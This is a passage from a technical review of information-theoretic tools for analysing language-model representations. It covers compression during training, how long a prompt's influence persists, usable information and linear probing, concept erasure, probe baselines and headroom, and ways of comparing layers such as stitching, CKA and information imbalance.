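They applied this to saved versions of OLMo2 7B from different stages of its training. Information about both the current (input) token and the next (output) token rose at first. Around the time the model's loss began to level off, information about the current token started to fall, while information about the next token stayed high. When the labels were groups of three or four tokens, both kinds of information fell. OLMo2 32B behaved similarly, but the 1B model compressed little and drifted slowly away from the supposed optimum.

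That optimum is the point where the two amounts of information are equal. Across 47 models from six families, the ratio of output to input information correlated at 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks. Input information alone correlated at −0.38, and output information alone had almost no correlation. The models also differ in their data and training recipes, so these correlations don't show that compression improves performance.

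In this study, "discarded" means only that the direction of a state depends less on which token, or short group of tokens, the model has just read. The estimate leaves out the length of the state and everything about the prompt beyond four tokens. It can fall even if every prompt still has its own state, and Conklin and colleagues say they do not estimate the true entropy.

A ratio near 1 is useful for comparing models, but it also doesn't establish that a model's compression is optimal. By the data processing inequality, a state cannot contain more information about the output than about the full input. The inequality does not apply when the input is labelled only by its current token, because the state also depends on earlier tokens. If an earlier token determines the next one, a state could record only that earlier token and have more information about the output than about the current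 token.

### How the trace of a prompt fades

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, asked how long a prompt affects a model's states. The title refers to black holes, which keep only a few properties of the matter that formed them. Xiang placed two different prompts before the same human-written text and measured how much the states differed at each position in that text. Because the text is identical, any difference must come from the prompts. Averaging over several texts isolates the part of the difference that does not depend on which text follows the prompts.

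This difference is roughly proportional to t^(−α) after t further tokens, so it fades faster when α is larger. The table gives α for three models, averaged over four kinds of prompt pair.

| Model | Layer 1, untrained | Layer 1, trained | Last layer, untrained | Last layer, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

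When the text after the prompt becomes 64 times longer, the difference between two prompts in the last layer of Pythia 160M falls to about 6% of its earlier size in the trained model and 22% in the untrained one. Training therefore makes the difference fade faster, and in this model the change came early, between training steps 128 and 512. In the last layer of the trained model, the difference between two unrelated sentences started out larger than the effect of changing one word but faded about as fast (α of 0.70 and 0.69).

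Xiang attributes the fading to dilution. If attention were uniform, a prompt of 30 tokens would receive 3% of the attention after 970 further tokens. But later tokens absorb some information from the prompt and pass it on, which Xiang calls relay. In the untrained network, relay accounts for most of the remaining difference beyond the first layer, and early training weakens it.

For a common class of transformers with L layers and a prompt of P tokens, Xiang proves that the difference is at most a constant times P(L + ln t)^(L−1)/t. The proof assumes that the vectors entering normalization stay away from zero. The bound implies that the difference approaches zero as t grows, but in trained networks the constant is so large that the bound is uninformative for texts of realistic length. The exponents in the table were measured, not derived from the theorem.

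An intervention supports the dilution explanation. Xiang raised the attention scores of prompt tokens by an amount that grows with the length of the text, to offset their shrinking share of attention. In the last layer of the trained Pythia 160M, α fell from 0.65 to 0.25. An equally strong boost to the tokens just after the prompt lowered α only to 0.53. The boost to the prompt also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, by 16%, so the altered network no longer behaves quite like the original.

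In this study, "forgotten" means that the difference due to the prompt has become small compared with the ordinary variation between texts. The two prompts can still produce different states, so the result does not conflict with the collision tests, where the smallest distances did not shrink as prompts grew longer. Those tests mostly compared prompts with different endings, whereas Xiang keeps the ending the same and moves the difference further back in the text.

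When a model writes its own continuation, information about the prompt can also persist in the text. Xiang had models continue from pairs of prompts and trained a simple classifier to identify the prompt from a short window of later output. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. When the prompts were in two different languages, it still identified the right one 81% of the time for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 84% for Pythia 160M. When the text after the prompt was fixed, the trace of the prompt's language faded from the hidden states about as fast as the trace of a single changed word. It lasted in the models' own output because each new token followed text already written in that language.

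## What can a reader of limited power extract from a representation?

If a layer gives every prompt its own state, that state carries as much information about any target as the prompt does. So does an encrypted copy of the prompt, but a reader would find it much harder to work out the target from the encrypted copy. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) measure this difference by keeping Shannon's definitions but limiting the predictors a reader may use.

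### Usable information

A *predictive family* V is a set of predictors, each of which takes either a state z or a blank input ∅ and outputs a probability for every value of the target Y. The reader must be free to ignore the state, so if a predictor in V outputs a forecast for any input, V must also contain a predictor that outputs that same forecast for every input. A family of neural networks can meet this condition because setting some of a network's weights to zero makes it ignore its input.

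The uncertainty that remains for such a reader is the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in V can reach or approach:

H_V(Y|Z) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f\[Z\](Y)],

H_V(Y) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f\[∅\](Y)].

*Usable information* is the reduction that the state makes possible:

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z).

If V contains every possible predictor, the lowest expected log loss is the conditional entropy H(Y|Z), so usable information equals mutual information. If instead Y is a number and each predictor in V outputs a normal distribution with variance 1/2, centred on a linear function of the state, the log loss in nats is the squared error plus a constant. Usable information then equals Var(Y)·R², where R² is the share of the variance that linear regression explains. Researchers who report the R² of a linear probe are therefore estimating usable information for a family they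 have chosen.

Usable information is never negative, and it is zero when the state and the target are independent. On a single example, however, the state can make the reader's prediction worse. A reader who gives the true label a probability of 0.5 without the state and 0.1 with it loses about 2.3 bits.

Limiting the family also makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues bound the gap between the true value and an estimate from N examples. The bound has one term for the complexity of V and another for chance variation, and both typically shrink as 1/√N. Mutual information between long lists of numbers is much harder to estimate. One popular estimator cannot exceed the logarithm of the training batch size.

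### Two bits and their exclusive or

In the running example, let a and b be the first and last binary digits of x. They are independent fair bits. The target T is again a XOR b (the *exclusive or*), which is 1 when a and b differ. A linear reader computes the score s = w₁a + w₂b + c and forecasts T = 1 with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

This reader gets 0 bits about T from the pair (a, b). The scores for (0,0) and (1,1) add up to 2c + w₁ + w₂, and so do the scores for (0,1) and (1,0). The average score m is therefore the same when T = 0 as when T = 1. Log loss is convex in the score, so replacing every score with m cannot raise the expected loss. A reader that gives every input the same score makes no use of the state, so its best forecast is 1/2, which has an expected loss of 1 bit.

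Suppose a later layer computes a XOR b and keeps only the result, t. With the score w(t − 1/2), the loss approaches zero as w grows, so the same reader can extract the full bit.

| | Pair (a, b) | Single bit a XOR b |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | 4 | 2 |
| Mutual information with T | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Linearly usable information about T | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Linearly usable information about a | 1 bit | 0 bits |

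Suppose one representation stores two independent fair bits and another stores only their exclusive or, T. The pair determines T, so by Blackwell's theorem an unlimited reader can do at least as well with the pair on every decision. A linear reader who wants T does better with the single bit. Computing the exclusive or is a garbling of the pair, but it raises the usable information about T from 0 bits to 1. The data processing inequality rules out such an increase in mutual information. Xu and colleagues regard capturing this increase as the purpose of measuring usable information, because a network that extracts features also makes information easier to use.

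How much can be extracted depends on the family of functions the reader may use. Since a XOR b = a + b − 2ab, a reader who may use the product ab as well as a and b can recover the full bit a XOR b from the pair.

Usable information also depends on direction, which is why the notation contains an arrow. A linear reader gets nothing about T from the pair, but it can gain 1 bit about the pair from T, because knowing T narrows the pair from four possibilities to two. Cryptography relies on more extreme cases, functions that are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse.

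### The same text, different readers

In *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens as the reader to measure each layer's usable information about an answer that appears in the prompt but may conflict with what the model learned in training. In several language models, this information rose through a run of intermediate layers, then levelled off or fell. When Llama 2 7B answered from its best layer instead of its last, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 54% to 71%.

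The family contains only one reader, the lens, so a low value at an early layer may mean only that the lens does not suit that layer's states. The fall near the end is less likely to have this cause, because the lens is the model's own final scoring step, so the model does give the answer less probability at the last layer.

People and machines can also differ as readers. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) studied how much the text of over six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, reveals about whether an AI agent would select each product. The information that fine-tuned language models could extract rose by 0.143 bits after the release of ChatGPT, more than 40% of the largest possible increase. A study with human readers found little or no change in the information that people could use.

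### Representations made for a particular reader

The definition of sufficiency depends on the reader. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020), call a representation *V-sufficient* for Y if no other representation of the input gives V more usable information about Y. For linear readers, the pair (a, b) is sufficient for T but not V-sufficient, while the single bit is both sufficient and V-sufficient.

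Dubois and colleagues wanted a matching notion of minimality because a predictor fitted to a few hundred examples can do well on them by using a distinction unrelated to the label, and then fail on new examples. To find how many such distinctions are available, they take the inputs that share a true label, assign them arbitrary new labels, and measure how well V can predict those labels from the representation. A V-sufficient representation is *V-minimal* if the average usable information about the arbitrary labels is as low as possible. When the input determines the true label, the lowest value is zero.

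"Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck" considers representations that let a family of predictors, V, predict the label as well as possible. Such a representation is V-minimal if it keeps as little other information that V can use as possible. The paper proves, for log loss and labels that the input determines, that every predictor in V that best fits the training examples on a V-minimal representation also achieves the lowest possible expected loss on new ones. To produce these representations, the paper trains additional predictors to predict random labels within each class, while training the encoder to make them fail. Across 562 trained networks, V-minimality was highly correlated with performance on new data.

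If V contains every predictor, these definitions reduce to ordinary minimal sufficiency. If V is more limited, a layer can keep every input distinct and still be V-minimal, which ordinary minimality allows only when every input requires a different forecast. For example, suppose the predictors in V can use only the first number in a state. Then the state (a XOR b, a) is V-sufficient and V-minimal for T, although it separates all four values of (a, b).

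### Erasing what a linear reader can use

Some researchers want to prevent readers from extracting certain information from a representation, such as a person's gender. *LEACE* (2023) shows that no linear predictor of a label beats the best constant prediction under any convex loss if and only if the average representation is the same in every class. Equivalently, every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with the label.

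The pair (a, b) satisfies this condition for T. The states with T = 0 are (0,0) and (1,1), and those with T = 1 are (0,1) and (1,0). Both classes have the average (1/2, 1/2).

One direction of the proof generalises the argument about scores. For a convex loss, replacing the scores in a class with their average never raises the expected loss. If the classes have the same average state, they also have the same average score, so a constant score does at least as well as the original predictor. Conversely, if the average states differ, a small weight along their difference lowers the log loss. A projection can therefore erase a two-class label by removing the direction that joins the two averages, as *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) explains.

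The convexity condition matters because the error rate is not a convex loss. The rule "answer 1 unless both bits are 0" separates the four states with a straight line and gets T right in three of them. A label can therefore pass the test for perfect linear erasure even though a linear classifier still predicts it with 75% accuracy.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves, under certain assumptions, that the output of a later classifier with two classes cannot reveal a label erased in this sense, but that the output of a classifier with more classes can reveal it completely. For example, a linear classifier with four classes can identify the exact pair, and anyone who sees its output can look up T.

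Equal class averages do not prevent a slightly stronger reader from predicting the class. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) extends the sufficient condition to polynomials. If the averages of all products of up to N coordinates are the same in every class, no polynomial predictor of degree N beats a constant forecast under a convex loss. The pair (a, b) does not meet this condition at degree two, because the average of ab is 1/2 when T = 0 and 0 when T = 1.

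### When the probe does the work

A high probe score may not show that the model computed the property being probed, for two reasons. First, the probe may have learned to compute the property itself. A language model's layers normally give different prompts different representations, so a sufficiently powerful probe with enough labelled examples could compute almost any property of the prompt from those representations, even in an untrained network. Second, the prompt's wording may reveal the answer, so the model need not have computed anything.

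Early replies dealt with the power of the probe. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks*, in which the same probe has to predict labels assigned to words at random. A probe that does well on these can memorise, so its score on the real task is weak evidence about the representation. In 2020 Elena Voita and Ivan Titov measured *description length*, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the hidden states, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Labels that are hard to extract take more bits, even if the probe's final accuracy is high.

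In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt describes imaginary boxes that take a hard logical formula as input. One outputs values for the variables that make the formula true, if such values exist, but replaces 0 and 1 with two nonsense words without revealing which is which. Another outputs a serial number unique to the formula. Both outputs determine whether the formula has a solution, so they have the same mutual information with the answer. But the first output leaves the reader with little work to do, while the serial number doesn't help at all. Hewitt concludes that "a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict."

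Saying that a representation makes a property easier to extract requires a baseline for comparison. The usual approach subtracts the score of a probe on a baseline B, such as the model's initial word vectors, from the score of a probe on the representation R. Hewitt shows how this can go wrong when the target is each word's part of speech. In a sentence that uses "record" once as a noun and once as a verb, a baseline probe that sees one word at a time gets 75% right. Suppose that R marks only the words used in an unusual role and is blank for the rest. A probe on R alone gets 25%, so the comparison yields −50 points, although R contains exactly the information that B lacks.

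*Conditional probing*, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives the second probe both R and B. Here the combined probe gets everything right, for a gain of 25 points. With log loss, the gain estimates

I_V(R→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|R,B).

In ELMo, a language model with two layers above its word vectors, earlier work had found parts of speech easier to read from the first layer than from the second. Conditioning on the word vectors roughly halved that difference. In RoBERTa, which has twelve layers, part-of-speech information that the word vectors did not supply remained accessible much deeper than the older comparison had suggested.

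By late 2026, baselines without access to hidden states were common. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence only if it beats both a baseline that always predicts the most common label and a classifier given the question's text. *Represented but misread* (2026) looks for information about authorship. It compares its linear probes with four baselines built from the text or its initial word vectors, and repeats the procedure with shuffled labels.

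Some probes clearly outperform classifiers that use only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes on Llama 3.1 8B by having them predict which capabilities a query required, using 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording. The probes were right 79% of the time on the main category, compared with about 62% for three text-only classifiers.

*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compares its probe with stronger baselines, including one that uses the entropy of the model's output. The probe predicts whether a model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. The score is the chance that a predictor ranks a sensitive case above an insensitive one. Adding hidden states to all the other predictors raised the score from 0.705 to 0.772. With 135 groups of problems, the 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.001 to 0.137, so the result is compatible with no gain.

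### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A baseline shows how much of a score the model need not have computed. It does not show how much anyone could have computed from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds that upper limit. Let T be the target, O some restricted information about the input, and I the full input. The *floor* and *ceiling* are the highest possible R² from each:

ρ_O² = 1 − E[Var(T|O)]/Var(T),

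ρ_I² = 1 − E[Var(T|I)]/Var(T).

The *headroom* is the difference, Δ = ρ_I² − ρ_O². If a probe on the representation H reaches R_H², it recovers this share of the headroom:

U_H = (R_H² − ρ_O²)/(ρ_I² − ρ_O²).

In the running example, let the target be x and let O be the first digit of x. The variance of x is 5.25, and knowing the first digit leaves an expected squared error of 1.25, so the floor is an R² of about 0.76. The ceiling is 1. Layer B leaves an error of 0.25, which gives an R² of 0.95 and a U_H of 0.8. Layer A leaves an error of 4, which gives a U_H of −2.2.

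That negative score is misleading, because A holds exactly the two digits that O lacks. Garg also defines a conditional version, in which the probe receives both H and O, and this score equals 1 for A. With ideal predictors, the ordinary score is never higher than the conditional one, so a low U_H may mean only that the representation lacks something O already supplies.

Garg tested the method on transformers trained to combine the results of 32 studies of one effect. The right weight for study i is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), where σᵢ² is the study's reported sampling variance and τ² is the variance of the true effects across studies. The model is not given τ², so it has to infer it from the spread of the reported effects. The main target was the logarithm of the total weight, and O was the list of sampling variances. Garg knew how the data were generated, so he could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly.

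He then changed the data so that most of the variation came from sampling noise. The table gives results for the largest model, which has about 794,000 parameters.

| | Total weight (log), before | After | τ², before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

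The data contained less information about τ², and the probe recovered about the same share of it. The raw scores are therefore misleading, because they suggest that the representation deteriorated. Conditional probing without a ceiling would also have been misleading, since with linear probes the gain for total weight fell from 0.58 to 0.31.

The model's prediction error rose twelvefold, and lost information does not account for all of the increase. The model's error went from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of an ideal estimator that knows τ², so the ideal estimator's own error rose about sixfold. Part of the remaining factor of two is unavoidable because the model has to infer τ² from poorer evidence, but the model may also have made worse use of what its states contained.

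Headroom disappeared in this experiment because the evidence stopped revealing the hidden variable, which lowered the ceiling. It can also disappear when the target stops depending on the hidden variable, which raises the floor. For example, if τ² is tiny compared with the sampling variances, those variances alone nearly determine the total weight, so even a probe score of 0.95 would not be evidence that the model had inferred τ².

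### Four published claims, read again

Garg then calculated floors for four well-known probing studies of language models and a game-playing transformer. For text, O consists of counts of short sequences of characters or words. Scores for places are R², and the rest are accuracies. When two scores are given, the first is for a smaller Llama 2 model and the second is for the 70B model. The ceiling is 1 in every case.

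| Target | Floor | Published or repeated probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| Location, US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| Location, New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Othello, black or white, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello, black or white, nonlinear probe | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
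| Othello, mine or theirs, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth, from number comparisons to translations | 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that Llama 2 represents the coordinates of places. Spelling alone partly predicts where a place is, but probes of the models predict location much better for places across the world and in the United States. In New York City, where names often contain boroughs and street numbers, the larger model's score is within the margin of error of the score from spelling alone and the smaller model's is below it, so these scores are not evidence that either model has a map of the city.

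In the board game Othello, placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of moves and found that probes could recover the board. Garg's floor accounts for who placed each disc but not for any flips. A linear probe for black, white or empty does worse than this floor. With labels relative to the player about to move ("mine" or "theirs"), a linear probe is right 99% of the time.

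The two sets of labels differ by an exclusive or. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "theirs" and white is to move. A linear reader may therefore be able to extract both whose disc it is and whose turn it is from a state, but not the colour. The nonlinear probe, which can combine the two, recovers 45% of the headroom for colour.

*The Geometry of Truth*, by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, reports directions in language models' hidden representations that separate true statements from false ones. In two datasets that compare numbers, wording alone predicts truth with 97% to 99% accuracy, so high accuracy from a probe trained and tested on either one is weak evidence that it detects truth. Transfer to a different topic is better evidence. After training on both number datasets, the published probes correctly classified about 97% of statements about Spanish–English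 translations, while the classifier that used only wording performed at chance.

Transfer did not always work, however. After training only on statements that one number is larger than another, the smaller model's probe correctly classified 7% of statements that one number is smaller, and the larger model's probe 55%. The smaller model's probe nearly always labeled true statements false and false ones true, so it had learned something other than truth.

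Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama 2 Chat. A classifier that sees only the conversation's wording does about as well on all four. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat wrote these conversations while playing users with the given attributes, so the wording was bound to reveal them. The scores therefore cannot show whether the model forms a representation of its user. Testing that would require conversations whose wording does not reveal the attributes.

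These shares are less exact than the ones for the 32 studies. Counts of character sequences can almost determine a short name, so an unlimited reader could in principle recover the name from them and do anything the full input allows. The floor would then nearly equal the ceiling, leaving almost no headroom. Garg instead sets the floor at what a few standard predictors can learn from the probe's own training examples. A better predictor could raise this floor and lower the recovered share, while a ceiling below 1 would raise any positive share. Garg treats the numbers as approximate for these reasons.

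### Who chooses the reader?

The usual complaint about usable information is that the researcher chooses V, the family of allowed probes. The Othello model's states contain more usable information about colour than disc placement does when the probes are nonlinear, but not when they are linear. In the experiment with 32 studies, the share recovered before the shift is 0.78 when measured against everything the input reveals, but 0.95 when both the probe and the ceiling are linear.

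Hewitt replies that V is a hypothesis about how a representation stores a property. "The board is linearly readable relative to the player to move" is a specific claim that could have been false. A claim that some huge network can read the board would be far less interesting, since such a network could also read it from the list of moves. He also considers the objection that a network's knowledge would grow whenever someone invented a better probe. He suggests that one can either accept this or hold that the better probe was always possible and that experiments give only a lower bound on what the network knows. The second answer requires a limit on possible probes, because otherwise everything in the input would count as known.

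Linear readers get the same amount from a layer after any rotation or rescaling, because they can undo the change in their own weights. Decision trees that test one coordinate at a time can't do this, so their results depend partly on which coordinates the network happens to use. Someone who thinks that rotating a layer leaves its content unchanged therefore has a reason to prefer linear readers to these trees. No similar argument favours linear readers over quadratic ones. Reporting results for a sequence of increasingly large families of readers is more informative than defending one family.

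The purpose of the analysis often determines which reader to choose. If a linear classifier is going to monitor a model, its designer needs to know what information is linearly usable. A developer worried about what an attacker could recover should choose the strongest reader the attacker could build, since that reader may recover information that a linear probe misses. For a question about the network itself, the natural reader is the rest of the network. Stitching comes close to this: it trains a map from one layer's states into the later part of another network. The limit on the reader then comes from that network and from the kind of map allowed, so the researcher still has a choice to make, though a much smaller one.

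## How do two layers compare?

In a plain feedforward network, a later layer can merge inputs that an earlier one separates, but not the reverse. Słowikowski and Majewski write a transformer layer as a matrix with one row per token position. The same rule holds for the whole matrix, but not for an individual row.

Suppose a transformer reads the number x of the running example as three tokens, its binary digits. The vector at the last position initially depends only on the last digit, as layer C does. If the next layer copies the middle digit to that position and the one after copies the first digit, the vector goes from two cells to the four cells of layer A and then to eight, and its information about x rises from 1 bit to 2 and then to 3. This increase doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the extra bits come from other positions and the whole layer has 3 bits throughout.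 At every depth, the vector at the first position can distinguish only the first digit. So layer 20 can have more information about the prompt than layer 5 at the last position, but never across all positions together.

The exact ordering usually ranks whole layers as equal. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that the final state at the last token is a function of the whole state at any layer. Since that one vector almost surely separates all prompts, every whole layer must too. All the layers then have the same partition, so no exact criterion can rank one above another. The same is true of layers from different models that read the same texts. Some function converts any of these states into any other, though it may be extremely complicated. To rank the layers, a comparison has to ignore small differences or limit the functions it allows.

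### Stitching and information about a target

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015 as a way to compare layers. Researchers freeze the early part of one network (the sender) and the later part of another (the receiver), then train a simple map between them, usually an affine one (linear plus a constant shift). If the combined network performs about as well as the receiver's original network, they count the two layers as functionally similar.

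Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give this practice a definition. Two representations Z₁ and Z₂ are functionally similar for a target Y when

I(Z₂;Y|Z₁) = I(Z₁;Y|Z₂) = 0.

Two layers are functionally similar for Y when someone who has the state of either layer would learn nothing more about Y from the other. Layers A and C are functionally similar for the parity of x because each determines it. They are not functionally similar for the middle digit, because A contains it and C doesn't.

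Almudévar and Ortega call Z₁ *perfectly stitchable* into Z₂ if some map lets the layers after Z₂ reach the same log loss from Z₁ as they reach from Z₂. They state that, when those layers make the best possible use of Z₂, this is equivalent to I(Z₂;Y|Z₁) = 0, meaning that Z₂ adds nothing about Y once Z₁ is known. This condition is sufficient because we can draw a substitute for Z₂ at random from its distribution given Z₁. The substitute has the same joint distribution with Y as Z₂ does, so the loss is the same.

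The other direction fails as stated. Let T again be the exclusive or of the first and last digits of x, which A and B determine together although neither gives any information about it alone. Any map from A to B, or from B to A, leaves the loss at 1 bit, so stitching is perfect both ways, yet I(T;B|A) is 1 bit. In a less artificial case, the target is a bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, and two noisy layers each match it 90% of the time, with independent errors. Either layer can replace the other without increasing the loss, but each would add about 0.21 bits to the information the other provides about the target.

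Perfect stitching in both directions therefore shows that two layers have equal *amounts* of information about the target. If the receiver's state is sufficient for the target, perfect stitching also shows that the layers have the same information about it. The stitched network then reaches the lowest loss that the input allows, which is possible only if the sender's state is sufficient too.

In practice both the map and the receiver's later part are limited, and Almudévar and Ortega handle this with usable information, the reduction in loss available to a stated family of readers. Their family contains the receiver's later part applied to Z₂, and the same part applied to every allowed transformation of Z₁. A reader with only Z₁ gets the best stitched loss. A reader with both states can choose between the stitched loss and the receiver's ordinary loss. Having Z₂ as well is therefore worth

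I_V(Z₂→Y|Z₁) = max(0, best stitched loss − ordinary loss).

Stitching therefore measures a conditional form of usable information. No reader in this family can combine the two states, which is why the gap can be zero in the two examples above.

The definition requires substitution to work in both directions, but most stitching studies report only one. As a practical score, Almudévar and Ortega divide the stitched network's accuracy by the receiver's own accuracy in each direction and keep the lower figure. They tested this on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image classifiers spanning 14 architectures. The difference between the two directions was most often near zero, but for many pairs it was large because one layer could replace the other but the reverse substitution failed.

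### Finer targets and richer maps

If two layers are functionally similar for a target Y, they are also similar for any coarser target computed from Y. This follows from the data processing inequality, since a function of Y cannot depend on Z₂ more than Y does once Z₁ is known. The strictest target is the input itself. Almudévar and Ortega call similarity for this target *representational similarity*, and for layers without noise it means that both layers partition the inputs in the same way.

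They tested the step from fine to coarse labels on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 classes grouped into 20 broader ones. With the same encoders used for both tasks, the similarity score was higher on the 20 broad classes than on the 100 narrow ones, with rare exceptions among pairs that were already very similar. This result goes somewhat beyond the theorem, which covers only perfect similarity. The score is probably higher on the broad task because a stitched network that mistakes one class for another in the same group still gets the broad class right.

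Representational similarity with limited maps is measured by R², the share of the variance in one layer's states that a map from the other layer can reproduce. The score is again the lower of the values for the two directions. Adding maps to the allowed family can never lower this score, because the previous best map is still available.

The running example shows how much the choice of allowed maps can matter. A linear map between the numbers that A and B store explains 16% of the variance in either direction. An unrestricted map explains 80% from B to A and 20% from A to B. These two figures differ because the score measures variance, which depends on the scale at which a layer stores each distinction. The middle digit, which both layers keep, is worth 2 in A's state and 1 in B's, so knowing it accounts for most of the variance in A's number and little of the variance in B's.

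Across the image classifiers, affine maps always scored at least as high as rotations with rescaling, which scored at least as high as rotations alone. This ordering is guaranteed because each family of maps includes the next, so it mainly confirms that the fitting worked. When the reconstruction score was close to 1, stitching almost always preserved more than 95% of the receiver's accuracy. Stitching also often succeeded when the reconstruction score was low, because a classifier needs only the part of the state relevant to the class.

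### What the common similarity scores estimate

Most published comparisons of layers train no map at all. They run both networks on the same inputs and compute a score from the two tables of states. Three scores are especially common:

- *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) measures how similar every pair of inputs is within each layer, then compares the two sets of similarities.
- *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) ranks all pairs of inputs by their distance in each layer and correlates the two rankings.
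- *SVCCA* keeps the directions in which each layer's states vary most, matches directions across the layers so that their values correlate as strongly as possible, and averages the correlations.

If A and B are tables of states with one row per input, and each column has an average of zero, then linear CKA is

‖BᵀA‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. When each state is a single number, this is the squared correlation. For layers A and C of the running example it is 0.2, although A determines C completely. The score is also the same in both directions, so it cannot reveal which of the two layers determines the other.

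Rotating a layer's states or rescaling them all by the same factor changes neither linear CKA nor RSA. Almudévar and Ortega therefore expected these scores to track how well one layer can be rebuilt from the other by a rotation and a rescaling. In fully connected networks they did, with an R² against the reconstruction score of 0.937 for CKA and 0.912 for RSA, compared with 0.650 for SVCCA. Almudévar and Ortega suggest that SVCCA does worse because it discards all but the top few directions.

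These correlations let CKA and RSA stand in for a usable-information measure within the tested range, but no theorem guarantees that the relationship holds in general. The test left out convolutional networks, where the scores and the stitching maps treat image locations differently. The whole study covers supervised vision models and no transformers, so applying its numbers to language models would require a new test.

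CKA may be unreliable outside that range. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations of text* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025) compared a list of 100,000 independent random numbers with a shorter list containing only some of them. With 2,500 samples, CKA was close to its maximum even when the shorter list contained only a small fraction of the numbers. Language model states have thousands of entries per token, so joining the vectors of 20 tokens produces a list of comparable length.

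CKA can also be a poor guide to stitching. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, a measure of the same type, bounds the error of a stitched network on new data. Such a bound can be loose, however. In *KLAS* (2026), Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues looked for good places to join a small vision transformer to a larger one. CKA identified 5.5% of the joins in a configuration that had worked well. Their own measure, which compares the class predictions of linear probes on the two layers, identified 88.9%. The result comes from one pair of models, and their measure uses labels, while CKA does not. The gap is still plausible, because CKA weighs all the variation in a state and a stitched classifier needs only some of it.

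### Are neighbours in one layer neighbours in the other?

Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, proposed a measure with a direction, the *information imbalance*. For each input, find its nearest neighbour in layer P. Then rank all the other inputs by their distance from it in layer Q, and note the rank of that neighbour. With N inputs,

Δ(P→Q) = 2/(N − 1) · (average rank in Q of the nearest neighbour in P).

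A value near 0 means that closeness in P predicts closeness in Q. A value near 1 means that it predicts nothing.

A standard illustration compares a number x with its square. Close values of x have close squares, but two numbers with nearly equal squares may have opposite signs. For a large sample of x spread evenly between −1 and 1, Δ is about 0 from x to x² and about 2/3 from x² to x. Acevedo and colleagues ran a similar test with noisy linear transformations and found that CKA, RSA and a measure of shared neighbours did not show the direction, since each gives one number per pair of representations.

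They then gave English sentences to two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B, and compared each model's first, central and last layers with all its other layers. Late layers predicted early ones much better than early layers predicted late ones. The central layers predicted most other layers well, and those layers predicted the central ones about equally well.

A later layer can predict an earlier one better than the earlier predicts the later without violating the data processing inequality. Information imbalance depends on how large the distinctions between inputs are, while the inequality concerns only which distinctions a state contains. Suppose an early layer has the state (u, v/1000) and a later one multiplies the second number by 1,000, giving (u, v), where u and v vary independently over the same range. Two inputs that are close in the later layer have similar values of both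 u and v, so they are also close in the early layer. Two inputs that are close in the early layer have similar values of u but may differ greatly in v, so they may be far apart in the later layer. The later layer is therefore the better predictor, even though each layer is an exact function of the other and so contains the same information.

The comparison also depends on which state is chosen. Acevedo and colleagues averaged the vectors of the last 20 tokens, but the inequality applies to whole layers, not to averages. An average of plain word vectors is the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". By a late layer, each vector also depends on the words before it, so the two sentences can have different averages. The later average can therefore contain information about word order that the earlier one lacks.

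Acevedo and colleagues conjecture that the asymmetry arises because a late layer needs detailed information about tokens to predict the next one, as early layers do, and also keeps some of the meaning worked out in the central layers. They tested only two models this way, and they leave open whether stitching or linear maps would show the same asymmetry.

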